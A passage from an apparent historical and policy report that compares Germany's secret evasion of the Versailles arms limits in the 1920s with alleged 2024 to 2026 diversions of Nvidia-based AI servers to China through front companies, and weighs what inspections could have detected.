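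The defence is weaker for some parts of the scheme. The treaty ordered Germany to close any unapproved establishment that designed arms, yet the IvS team worked in Kiel until 1925. The treaty also required Germany to stop its nationals from leaving to help train foreign forces, which is hard to reconcile with the crew training in IvS's contracts. And when the German navy paid for a prototype that no foreign navy had ordered, it came close to acquiring a submarine itself. According to the prosecutors, Krupp kept its link with IvS strictly secret because the breach was obvious.

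In January 1927, lawyers in the German defence ministry advised that the treaty was binding as German law. They warned that ministers who helped prepare the mobilisation of forces above the treaty limit could face trial.

The host governments knew different amounts about Germany's role. Finland's government discussed CV 707 at several meetings before the yard got the order, and an agreement that avoided naming Germany suggests that the Finns understood the boat was German. The Dutch government had dealt with IvS over the company's legal status, but that does not show whether the government knew about the German navy's money.

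### Captain Lohmann's money

Lohmann was a logistics specialist who ran the navy's transport division. In early 1923 his superiors also put him in charge of its secret funds, which helped to pay for rearmament. At least $25 million had come from the sale of warships and submarines that Germany scrapped on Allied orders. The navy's share of money voted during the occupation of the Ruhr added about $2.5 million, and smaller sums brought the total to nearly $30 million, according to the CIA article. Lohmann picked the only auditor who checked the accounts, and the auditor had no authority to question whether a payment was sensible or valid.

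In March 1925 Lohmann bought a controlling interest in a bank, the Berliner Bankverein, and used it to pass money to his projects. He subsidised the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach. In 1926 he bought another aircraft company outright, to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He also paid for the secret construction of motor torpedo boats. According to the CIA article, most of the aircraft and submarine work was sound and well run.

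As the funds ran down, Lohmann backed businesses that he hoped would replenish them, but they did badly. One company tried to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. His Berliner Bacon Company set out in 1926 to take the British bacon trade from the Danes, using refrigerated ships that could carry troops in wartime. The company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

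Lohmann's most expensive mistake was Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film company. He began to subsidise it in 1924 on condition that it made patriotic films. He also hoped to place intelligence agents in its foreign offices, because Germany could not post naval attachés to the former enemy countries. Phoebus had capital of about $1 million, and Lohmann provided more than $2.5 million.

Lohmann's superiors knew about only one of his five grants to the company, a bank loan that the government guaranteed in March 1926. He obtained their signatures by telling them that Lignose, a maker of film stock, would bear any loss, although he had already promised Lignose in writing that it would not have to pay. In 1927 he guaranteed two more loans by signing for the German state himself.

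### How Phoebus exposed the funds

Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, had been following the troubles of the German film industry and began to suspect that Phoebus had official support. A director who had resigned in disgust told him about Lohmann and the guaranteed loans. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927.

He thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right, and he did not know about the submarines. But he had also found Lohmann's connection with the Berliner Bankverein. Anyone who followed that bank's payments could have uncovered most of the secret programme. The bank's private shareholders were already angry about the losses, so they might have talked.

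To prevent this, the government quickly suspended Lohmann, put pressure on the newspaper and asked party leaders to keep quiet. Otto Gessler, the defence minister, and Admiral Hans Zenker, who now commanded the navy, both lost their posts in 1928. The Reichstag, the German parliament, approved 26 million marks to settle the affair. Lohmann was only forced to retire on a reduced pension, partly because a court martial might have made the treaty violations public.

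Only one member of the Reichstag, the Communist Ernst Schneller, accused the navy of breaking the treaty. He correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He added that Germany's former enemies were helping it prepare to attack the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German press ignored him. The French news agency Havas reported his charges without comment.

The American embassy in Berlin showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives. The CIA article reports no sign in German foreign ministry files that British or French diplomats had raised the matter, and concludes that their governments probably chose to ignore it. This conclusion is a guess, because the British and French diplomatic reports were not available when the article was written. Still, a French news agency had received a correct accusation, and nobody publicly challenged Germany afterward.

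The scandal made the secret programme better organised. According to the trial record in PHDN (1945), the navy's secret history describes rearmament from 1923 to 1927 as taking place "behind the back of the Reich Government and of the legislative body". From late 1927 a commission approved all secret military projects. It consisted of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office, so ministers could no longer blame the breaches on a reckless captain. A regular budget officer, with no power to start projects, now managed the navy's hidden money.

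Annual spending on the navy's illegal operations rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. This was apparently less than in Lohmann's time, although the CIA article describes it as considerably more. By the article's own figures, Lohmann spent nearly $30 million in about four and a half years, or more than $6 million a year, though some of that went on films and bacon. Schuessler records that after Hitler took power, the government greatly increased the secret budget and removed the commission's oversight.

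### Krupp in Sweden and Rheinmetall in Switzerland

German gunmakers also worked through foreign companies. The Allies had licensed Krupp to make only guns with a calibre above 17 centimetres and assigned smaller guns to Rheinmetall in Düsseldorf. Gustav Krupp, who ran the firm, later wrote that its machines and tools had gone "but the men remained", and he wanted to preserve their skill.

Under an agreement signed after the war, Krupp gave the Swedish arms maker Bofors its knowledge of gun steel and a licence to copy some Krupp artillery designs. In return, Krupp employees could enter the Bofors works at any time and ask for whatever information they wanted. Bofors also took over Krupp contracts to supply guns to the Netherlands and Denmark, which the treaty prevented Krupp from fulfilling in Germany.

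Krupp passed what it learned to the German defence ministry and brought German officers to Bofors to inspect guns and watch firing tests. This account comes from a history compiled in 1943 by Krupp's artillery department, which the Harvard Law School Library transcript quotes at length. Krupp had reason to stress its patriotic sacrifices, which it cited to the German high command in 1940 to justify higher prices. But it had less reason to invent the details of its contract with Bofors.

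Krupp's secret work inside Germany was more clearly illegal. On 25 January 1922 it made an unwritten agreement with the defence ministry to keep developing guns of 17 centimetres and below, which its Allied licence did not cover. In July 1925 Krupp and the army opened a design office in Berlin under the name of a front company, Koch and Kienzle. The office closed at the end of 1927, after the Control Commission's inspectors had left Germany, and its designers returned to Essen.

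Swedish law did not prohibit the arrangement with Bofors until 1935. The state controlled arms exports through licences, but had little control over who owned an arms factory or what it made. In January 1935 the Swedish government, formally Kungl. Maj:t (1935), sent parliament a bill to change this. It drew on an official inquiry, which had found that arms makers often told the government about an export order only when the goods were ready to leave. Nobody checked in depth whether customs declarations described the goods correctly. Bofors and its subsidiary made 78 per cent of Sweden's war material in 1932 and accounted for 95 per cent of the country's arms exports.

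Under the bill, arms makers needed a licence, and, except for very small producers, only Swedish citizens or Swedish-owned firms could get one. Companies had to issue shares in their owners' names. Officials could read a manufacturer's accounts, enter its factory at any time and ask about current orders. The bill in effect gave Sweden powers over its arms industry that the Allies no longer had over Germany's.

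Krupp sold its one-third share of Bofors to a Swedish group just before the law passed, according to Time's *World War*. Burns and Urquidi write that Krupp had controlled Bofors from 1925. A one-third share might have been enough for control if the other shareholders were divided. The law came too late to hinder German rearmament much, because by then Germany was rearming openly at home.

Rheinmetall had a similar arrangement in Switzerland. In 1929 it took control of an arms factory, Waffenfabrik Solothurn, and used it to develop and sell automatic weapons. Austria and Hungary bought its MG 30 machine gun, and German designers drew on that gun for the MG 34, the German army's standard machine gun at the start of the Second World War. Private companies could lawfully make arms in Switzerland, and foreign customers could see Solothurn's products. The factory's German ownership and the use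 of its designs in Germany therefore mattered more than any secret weapon on the site.

### Records that could have exposed the companies

Each company left ordinary business records, though some would have been more useful to an investigator than others.

| Case | Likely breach by Germany | Lawful abroad | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| IvS | Unapproved design work in Kiel; Germans training foreign crews; navy money for prototypes | Designing and building submarines for Turkey, Finland or Spain | Payroll, then the source of payment for CV 707 |
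| Lohmann's funds | Secret payments for forbidden weapons | Ordinary bank transfers and company investments | Accounts of the Berliner Bankverein |
| Krupp and Bofors | Secret gun design for the German army outside Krupp's licence | Licensing designs, foreign shareholdings until 1935, and licensed exports | Share register and visitor records at Bofors |
| Rheinmetall and Solothurn | Any unlicensed design work in Germany, or imports of the weapons | Private arms manufacture and sales | Share register, then design transfers to Germany |

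A share register would have helped most with Bofors, where Krupp's holding was large. It might have revealed less about IvS, because Krupp concealed the connection, as some front companies in the AI chip trade conceal the real buyer. The IvS payroll was harder to disguise, because the company's technical director had run submarine design at Krupp's shipyard and had brought his team from Kiel.

Customer records would have been misleading for the Turkish boats, since Turkey did order and receive them. For CV 707, however, the customer was IvS, a small design office that had ordered a complete warship before any navy had agreed to buy it. An investigator who asked the Turku yard who was paying would have had a good chance of tracing the money to the German navy. But that request would have had to come from Finland's government, which had approved the project.

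## AI servers diverted through front companies, 2024 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Sellers need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send them there, but for years they could ship the same chips to some Southeast Asian countries without one. Chinese customers who could not buy directly therefore had a reason to buy through companies in those countries.

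The largest documented case concerns servers, the computers that house the chips, made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of Supermicro's Taiwan office, who is still at large.

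### The alleged route to China

No trial has yet tested the prosecutors' account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the servers reached China in four steps:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, known in the indictment only as Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use.
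2. The defendants and the executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro, which often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

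The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a licence to send them to China.

Much of this would have looked like ordinary trade, because a manufacturer can lawfully sell to a foreign company and deliver through Taiwan. The alleged crime lay in the false statements about who would use the servers and in the final shipment.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give this as the value of the servers diverted to China. The firmest figure for diversion comes from prosecutors, who allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

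### Replica servers and swapped labels

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's own compliance staff, who check that sales follow export law, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

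The auditors also expected to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China.

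In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user listed in the export paperwork. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker reused some of the replicas. Security cameras filmed the two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the inspection.

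The simplest test would have been to switch on some of the servers and check which chips they contained, because a replica would not start up even if its serial number was convincing. The auditor would have had to choose which machines to test, since Company-1 could otherwise have kept a few working servers to show.

Without entering the warehouse, an auditor could also have asked the landlord named on the lease, or the electricity supplier, whether Company-1 had a site that could run the servers. A typical server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need around 21 megawatts before cooling, and few buildings have that much power available. Leaving such expensive servers in boxes was also odd, because chips lose value quickly as better ones come out.

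Neither test would have helped much if the person in charge of it sided with the seller. Captain Lohmann had picked his own auditor, and Chang allegedly tried something similar. Advance notice of visits was another weakness because it left time to prepare, as the delays to Allied inspections had in Germany.

### Sun's admission and Liaw's denial

Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Sun admitted to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges did not include the obstruction count.

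Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea settles Sun's guilt on the four counts and makes it much harder to dispute that there was a smuggling conspiracy. It does not prove that Liaw directed the scheme or that every detail in the indictment is right.

| Person or company | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Willy Sun | Broker who helped divert servers and stage replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
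| Wally Liaw | Supermicro co-founder who directed Company-1's orders | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Steven Chang | Taiwan manager who directed orders and managed audits | Fugitive |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Financed servers for Megaspeed and hid the real buyers | Charged in December 2026; fugitive |
| Supermicro | Manufacturer whose compliance team the defendants deceived | Not a defendant |
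| Megaspeed | Singapore company for which Shao placed orders | Not a defendant; under investigation |

Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it is cooperating with investigators. In August 2026 it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

Even if that is true, the company had given Liaw great influence. He had resigned from all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting problems. He returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Compliance staff would have found it hard to hold up orders that a founder and director wanted to ship.

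### Megaspeed and the new indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shao as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. It also links the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. Cloud companies rent out computing power, so they have an ordinary reason to buy chips in bulk.

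Prosecutors allege that Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, financed purchases of Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed and helped arrange their shipment to China. One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Shao's own companies allegedly served as fronts to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. If so, a seller who looked behind the company named on the order would have found Megaspeed, which was buying for someone else.

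The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It also says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be more convincing if the law firm compared its count with Nvidia's sales records and tested the machines, given what Supermicro's auditors allegedly counted.

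### How investigators found out

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check there and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation.

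The department's monitoring thus raised the first suspicion, before the request for sales records and the visit. But Nvidia did not decide to stop selling until at least several months after the investigation began, and the first charges to name Megaspeed came almost two years after it began.

The two departments published the timeline in November 2026.

Prosecutors have said less about how they discovered the Company-1 scheme. The growing orders had worried Supermicro's compliance team. In December 2026 the attorney general said the investigation had lasted more than a year, so it had probably begun before the Commerce Department visited the warehouse. If so, the inspectors may already have had reason to doubt what they saw.

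Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a possible customer (Reuters, *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology*, 2026). New cloud companies often have little revenue, so this did not prove wrongdoing, but Nvidia could have asked then who owned the company and who was paying.

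### Other cases and the total number of chips

EconoTimes counts five federal prosecutions, including the Supermicro one, with 14 defendants in all. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer was a supposed property company that had completed no deals. A Los Angeles case involved shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which required a licence at the time. In Houston, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand. Some defendants in the five prosecutions have pleaded guilty, but in one case a court excluded key evidence. In early October 2026 prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

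Taiwan is also bringing cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

Court cases give only a minimum size for the trade, because they leave out undetected smuggling. They also give values in dollars, which are hard to compare with a limit on chips or training compute. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s and $2.5 billion about 80,000. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because the price of a server also covers its other parts and because B200s cost more, though each does more work.

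Even 16,000 H100s, the lower figure, could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 hours when running at half speed. The MIRI draft treaty would ban new training above that level. If one customer had received all the servers, a few weeks of alleged diversion could therefore have supplied a cluster far bigger than any the draft would leave unmonitored.

Estimates of the whole trade vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000. The top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom, so it is a poor basis for judging whether enforcement is working. The estimate also covers only 2024, before the largest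 shipments alleged in the Supermicro case.

Nvidia argues that smuggling is not worthwhile because the company gives no service or support to diverted systems. The lack of support probably makes these servers less reliable and more expensive to run. But if the allegations are right, buyers in China still bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in a few weeks.

### How far the comparison with IvS holds

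The best historical match for Company-1 is the order that IvS, the Dutch submarine design company, placed for the Finnish-built prototype CV 707. In both cases a lawful company in a third country placed the order, and the paperwork did not name the real customer. The rest of IvS's business fits less well, because Turkey and Finland wanted their submarines for their own use.

The legal position is also different, because Germany was bound by a treaty that banned submarines, and its own navy paid to get round the ban. China has never agreed to go without American chips. A Chinese company that buys smuggled servers may be helping someone break US law, but it is not breaking an international limit on AI, because none exists. The charges are against individuals, and prosecutors say the purpose was to make money.

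The evidence that the Chinese state was behind the smuggling is weak. The alleged customer with military ties may have been buying for its own business. The Straits Times reports that US intelligence agencies are still trying to establish what relationship Alice Huang had with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Even proof of such a relationship would not show that the Chinese government had organised the smuggling.

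Under a treaty, the state's role in smuggling would matter mainly for deciding how to respond, because smuggled chips provide the same computing power whoever arranged the shipment. But a government that had signed the treaty would be responsible for finding them on its territory. At present, US officials can trace a server through Taiwan or Singapore with local help, but they lose track of it at the Chinese border.

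Help from local authorities also has limits. Singapore joined the visit to Megaspeed, but its police were investigating false declarations under Singaporean law, not breaches of American export rules. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. The Netherlands and Finland likewise had no duty to enforce the Treaty of Versailles against a company that was obeying their laws.

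The largest practical difference is that the front companies moved servers, whereas IvS preserved design skill and passed it back to Germany. IvS did not have to remove anything from a declared site, so it needed no replicas. A diverted server has to leave the place where its owner says it is. Someone then has to explain the gap or fill it, which gives an inspector a chance to notice the diversion.

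A server can also be used soon after it arrives, whereas the German navy waited thirteen years after the founding of IvS for its first new submarine. But the designers' skill grew with each boat they worked on. Chips become outdated, so a country that relied on smuggled ones would have to keep smuggling, and each shipment would give investigators another chance to catch it.

The Supermicro scheme also had to deceive more people than IvS did. IvS belonged to the shipyards whose work it hid, so its owners had good reason to keep quiet. Company-1 allegedly had to mislead the manufacturer's compliance staff as well as the US government, with the help of brokers and a shipping company. Any of these people could become a witness. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, whereas Germans who revealed secret arms depots in the 1920s risked a trial for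 treason.

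## German military schools and test sites in the Soviet Union

The German navy's submarine designers worked abroad, using a Dutch company as cover. The German army went further and made secret arrangements with the Soviet armed forces. Between 1922 and 1933 it used Soviet territory to build aircraft, train pilots and tank officers, and test poison gas.

### Rapallo and what each side wanted

Germany and Soviet Russia were both outsiders in Europe after the First World War, and both were hostile to the new Polish state between them. From 1920 Seeckt, the German army's commander, hoped to move to Russia some of the arms industry that the Treaty of Versailles restricted in Germany. Around the end of that year he set up a small secret office, Special Group R, to deal with the Red Army.

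On 16 April 1922 Germany and Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Rapallo, in which they dropped their claims on each other for debts and damages, restored diplomatic relations and agreed favourable terms of trade. Within a week the Daily Mail had printed what it said was a secret military agreement. *Współpraca Reichswehry i Armii Czerwonej przed 1933 rokiem* (Fudalej, 2017), a study based on German archives, concludes that there was none. A month after the signing, Seeckt wrote that no military agreement existed yet, but that it helped Germany if others believed in one. The treaty did improve relations, which opened the way for the two armies to negotiate.

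The Red Army wanted German help with its arms industry and officer training, and in return the Germans wanted somewhere to practise with forbidden weapons. Speidel (1953), in *Reichswehr und Rote Armee*, described the German army's fear of becoming a police force that had lost touch with modern war. He was an air officer who knew the programme from 1927, but he wrote from memory because the army had destroyed most of the documents while the programme was running.

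Germany paid for almost everything at the training and test sites, so they cost the Soviet Union very little. Soviet officials also feared that if they ended the work, Germany would find another partner, probably one hostile to the Soviet Union.

### The Junkers factory at Fili

The first joint projects were arms factories, and they went badly. In November 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers agreed to run a factory at Fili, near Moscow, and produce 300 military aircraft a year. The agreement was a business concession, an arrangement under which several German companies worked in Soviet industry.

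The Fili factory employed about 1,000 people but never had enough money. By the time Junkers handed it to the Soviet government on 1 March 1927, it had produced only about 170 aircraft, many of them assembled from German parts. That was less than seven months' output at the planned rate. The losses helped to bring Junkers close to bankruptcy. The Soviet side did better, because by early 1926 it had the drawings and technical data it needed to start making its own all-metal aircraft.

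In August 1923 the Germans set up a front company, the Company for the Promotion of Industrial Enterprises (Gefu), to coordinate such projects. Gefu helped found a poison gas factory near Samara that never began production. Gefu also failed to hide its activities from the British and French. The army dissolved it in 1926 and gave its unfinished business to a second company, Wiko.

One large order did reach Germany. In 1924 the army bought between 300,000 and 400,000 artillery shells from Soviet factories. It delayed collecting them until 1926, partly to avoid trouble during the Locarno negotiations, and then shipped them to the Baltic ports of Stettin and Pillau.

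### The flying school at Lipetsk

During the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the German army ordered about 100 fighter planes from the Dutch company Fokker. The planes arrived after the crisis, and the army could not keep them in Germany while Allied inspectors were there. In April 1925 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to open a German flying school at Lipetsk, about 400 km from Moscow. Test flights began that summer, and regular courses ran from 1926 to 1933.

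About 60 Germans lived at Lipetsk all year. Trainees and test staff brought the number to about 200 in summer, and to 300 after 1930. Officially they were the fourth squadron of a Soviet air unit, and a few outdated Soviet reconnaissance planes stood on the airfield to make this believable. According to *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007), the Soviet unit left for the Far East in 1929, so the disguise was probably less convincing after that.

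The school trained about 120 fighter pilots and about 100 observers, who navigated, took photographs and directed artillery fire from the air. Three trainee pilots and one instructor died.

The pilots trained on Fokkers that were wearing out, and Germany could not spare newer models to replace them. The Fokkers also climbed poorly and lacked oxygen equipment, so pilots spent less time at high altitude and more on low-level attacks. By the end of the 1920s, they were testing fighters with bombs attached, an early form of fighter-bomber.

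Lipetsk was also where the army tested new aircraft with their weapons. A manufacturer could design and fly a plane in Germany as long as it looked civilian, but guns and bombsights gave it away. German crews therefore flew the planes to Lipetsk, crossing the Baltic states at high altitude without landing. After trials in 1931 the army chose six types as its standard models:

- two fighters
- two short-range reconnaissance planes
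- two long-range reconnaissance planes that could also serve as light bombers

The army prepared these aircraft types for mass production but did not order production, because they would soon have been out of date. When Germany began building its new air force in 1933, the designs were ready for the factories.

Speidel put the school's running costs at 2 million marks a year. His figure left out most of the construction and the Fokker aircraft, which the army bought with money meant for resistance in the Ruhr. In 1929 and 1930, all the work in the Soviet Union took about a tenth of a secret military budget of 65 million marks a year. By Fudalej's figures, the work in the Soviet Union made up less than 1 per cent of German defence spending.

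### The tank school at Kama

The tank school was near Kazan, about 800 km east of Moscow. The two sides signed the agreement on 9 December 1926 and planned to open the school the next year, but diplomatic complications and a lack of equipment delayed it until 1929. The Germans called it Kama, a code name made from "Kazan" and "Malbrandt", a German officer. Germany bore almost all the costs, while the Red Army supported its own students and paid for the fuel and ammunition they used.

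Few Germans studied there. Ten officers took the first two-year course in 1929 and 1930, eleven took the second, and ten began a third in 1933. None ranked above captain, and they mostly practised with platoons of a few tanks. The aim was to produce instructors who could later train many more men. The Red Army sent more students, rising from 10 in 1929 to 100 in 1932.

The students needed tanks, which Germany could not legally make or own. In 1929 it sent six experimental tanks, each called a Grosstraktor, or "large tractor". The paperwork described them as tractors for a farm that Krupp ran in southern Russia. This was plausible because Krupp did have a farm there, on more than 50,000 hectares for which it had obtained a 24-year concession in 1922. Only someone who looked at the "tractors" or visited the farm could have found the lie. Some Polish historians later wrote that Krupp's land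 had held a tank factory, and Fudalej suspects that these shipping papers may have started the story.

German engineers tested and improved the vehicles at Kama until the school closed in 1933. Germany never mass-produced the Grosstraktor, but *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, says that designs tested at Kama led to the Panzers I to IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production. If so, the six prototypes contributed mainly design experience to the tanks that entered service. The aircraft tested at Lipetsk had a more direct route into service because the army had already chosen them for production.

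### The gas tests at Tomka

Joint gas tests began in 1926 at Podosinki, near Moscow, where aircraft spread chemicals over a test range. The Germans worked through a front company called the Company for Agricultural Articles. In 1928 they moved to a site near Volsk, about 100 km north of Saratov, which they code-named Tomka, although no town of that name existed.

At Tomka, German and Soviet scientists tested new gases, ways of spreading them and treatments for the injured. The trials ended in 1931 and, according to Johnson, convinced German commanders that gas did not fit the mobile warfare they were planning. The trials were still useful to the army, which learned not to rely on a weapon that would have been expensive to develop.

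### A host outside the treaty

The Control Commission had no authority outside Germany. The Soviet Union had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, so it could legally own tanks and military aircraft, and it had no duty to admit inspectors or report what the Germans were doing there. It did not join the League of Nations until 1934, so a League investigation would also have had to start in Germany. A treaty on AI would have the same gap if a country outside it hosted a member's data centres.

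The Soviet government knew a great deal about the sites. Soviet mechanics worked in the Lipetsk workshops day and night, and a Soviet officer monitored the school's contacts with the outside world. But the Red Army had good reason to keep the secret. It received German training manuals and examined the new aircraft, which its pilots also flew. In a report that Johnson found in the Russian military archive, a Red Army officer credited Kama with the redesign of most Soviet armoured vehicles. Speidel complained that the Soviet side gave little in return and mostly showed the Germans obsolete aircraft.

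Germany, by contrast, was clearly breaking the treaty. Fudalej argues that building the tanks in Germany was already a breach, as was the army's possession of them, and so rejects the claim by General Walther Nehring, who wrote a history of the German tank force, that the cooperation had not violated the treaty. The treaty also banned arms imports, so the Soviet shells were illegal once they reached Stettin.

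Part of every project therefore took place in Germany, where inspectors could in principle have examined it, for example at the factories that built the tanks or the ports that received the shells. The Control Commission could have looked for the shells and for signs of Fili and the early work at Lipetsk before it left, but Tomka opened a year after its departure and Kama two years after.

### The exposure of December 1926

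Johnson writes that the owner of Junkers, after heavy losses in Russia, leaked details of the programme to Reichstag members. Frederick Voigt, the Manchester Guardian's Berlin correspondent, obtained details of the Junkers agreement. He also learned of plans for poison gas factories and of a Soviet munitions ship that had sunk in the Baltic, according to an extract from Frank McDonough's *The Weimar Years* on the blog Far Outliers (2024). The story broke during the last negotiations over the Control Commission's departure.

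- **3 December:** The Manchester Guardian published Voigt's report on munitions shipments from Russia and the army's secret dealings there.
- **6 December:** Vorwärts, the newspaper of Germany's Social Democrats, reported the arrival of Soviet shells.
- **9 December:** German and Soviet representatives signed the agreement for the tank school.
- **10 December:** Stresemann and his French counterpart, Aristide Briand, received the Nobel Peace Prize for improving relations between their countries, as The Weimar Republic's *December 1926* records.
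- **11 December:** The Allies announced the Control Commission's departure.
- **16 December:** Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, repeated many of the charges in the Reichstag and added others.
- **17 December:** The government lost a vote of no confidence and resigned.

Scheidemann named Special Group R, both front companies and the Junkers contract, and described three ships that had brought munitions from Leningrad to Stettin. Members shouted "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out (Papers Past's *German Politics*). Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer the speech, saying it dealt with past events (Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926)). German Communists, embarrassed that Moscow had armed the Reichswehr, denied the story. One of them, Wilhelm Pieck, said the munitions had come from Sweden and Finland (Otago Daily Times' *German Politics* (1926)).

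The vote against the government succeeded because members of the Reichstag were dissatisfied with Gessler, the defence minister, who had been weak in dealing with Nationalist attempts to control the army, according to the Auckland Star's *German Political Crisis* (1926). The government's fall therefore did not mean that the Reichstag had voted to end the work in Russia.

Scheidemann had also revealed much more about factories and shells than about training. In a detailed 1927 article on the cooperation, a Polish officer named Fili, the gas factory and both front companies, but did not mention German officers training in Russia. The exposed projects were failing anyway, so the army lost little by giving them up. It decided on 28 February 1927 to close Wiko, Junkers handed over Fili the next day, and Lipetsk then expanded.

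The army also had political protection. Johnson describes the German government as largely ignorant of the work, but according to the editor's introduction to Speidel's article, the chancellors, defence ministers and foreign ministers of the period knew about it. This account draws on later statements by several generals, who had an interest in sharing the responsibility, but it helps to explain why a change of government made so little difference.

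The revelations did not delay the inspectors' withdrawal, although Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament on 24 November that some disarmament points were still under negotiation (Hansard, 1926).

### Traces of the programme and who saw them

Speidel believed the secrecy had held to the end, but Fudalej says the Germans themselves knew it had not. The work left traces in several countries. Most of the disguises in the table come from Speidel's account.

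| Trace | Disguise | People who noticed or had a chance to |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Officers left the army list and used genuine passports with false names and occupations | Border officials in Lithuania and Latvia |
| Visits to Soviet manoeuvres | German officers first posed as delegations of communist workers | Soviet troops and other guests |
| Shipping | Ordinary freight from Stettin to Leningrad; small boats with officers as crew for bombs | Dock workers and customs staff |
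| Payments | Invented items in the defence budget | The finance minister, an audit official and budget specialists from two parties |
| Fatal accidents | Coffins went home in crates marked as machine parts | A few German customs officers who knew the secret |

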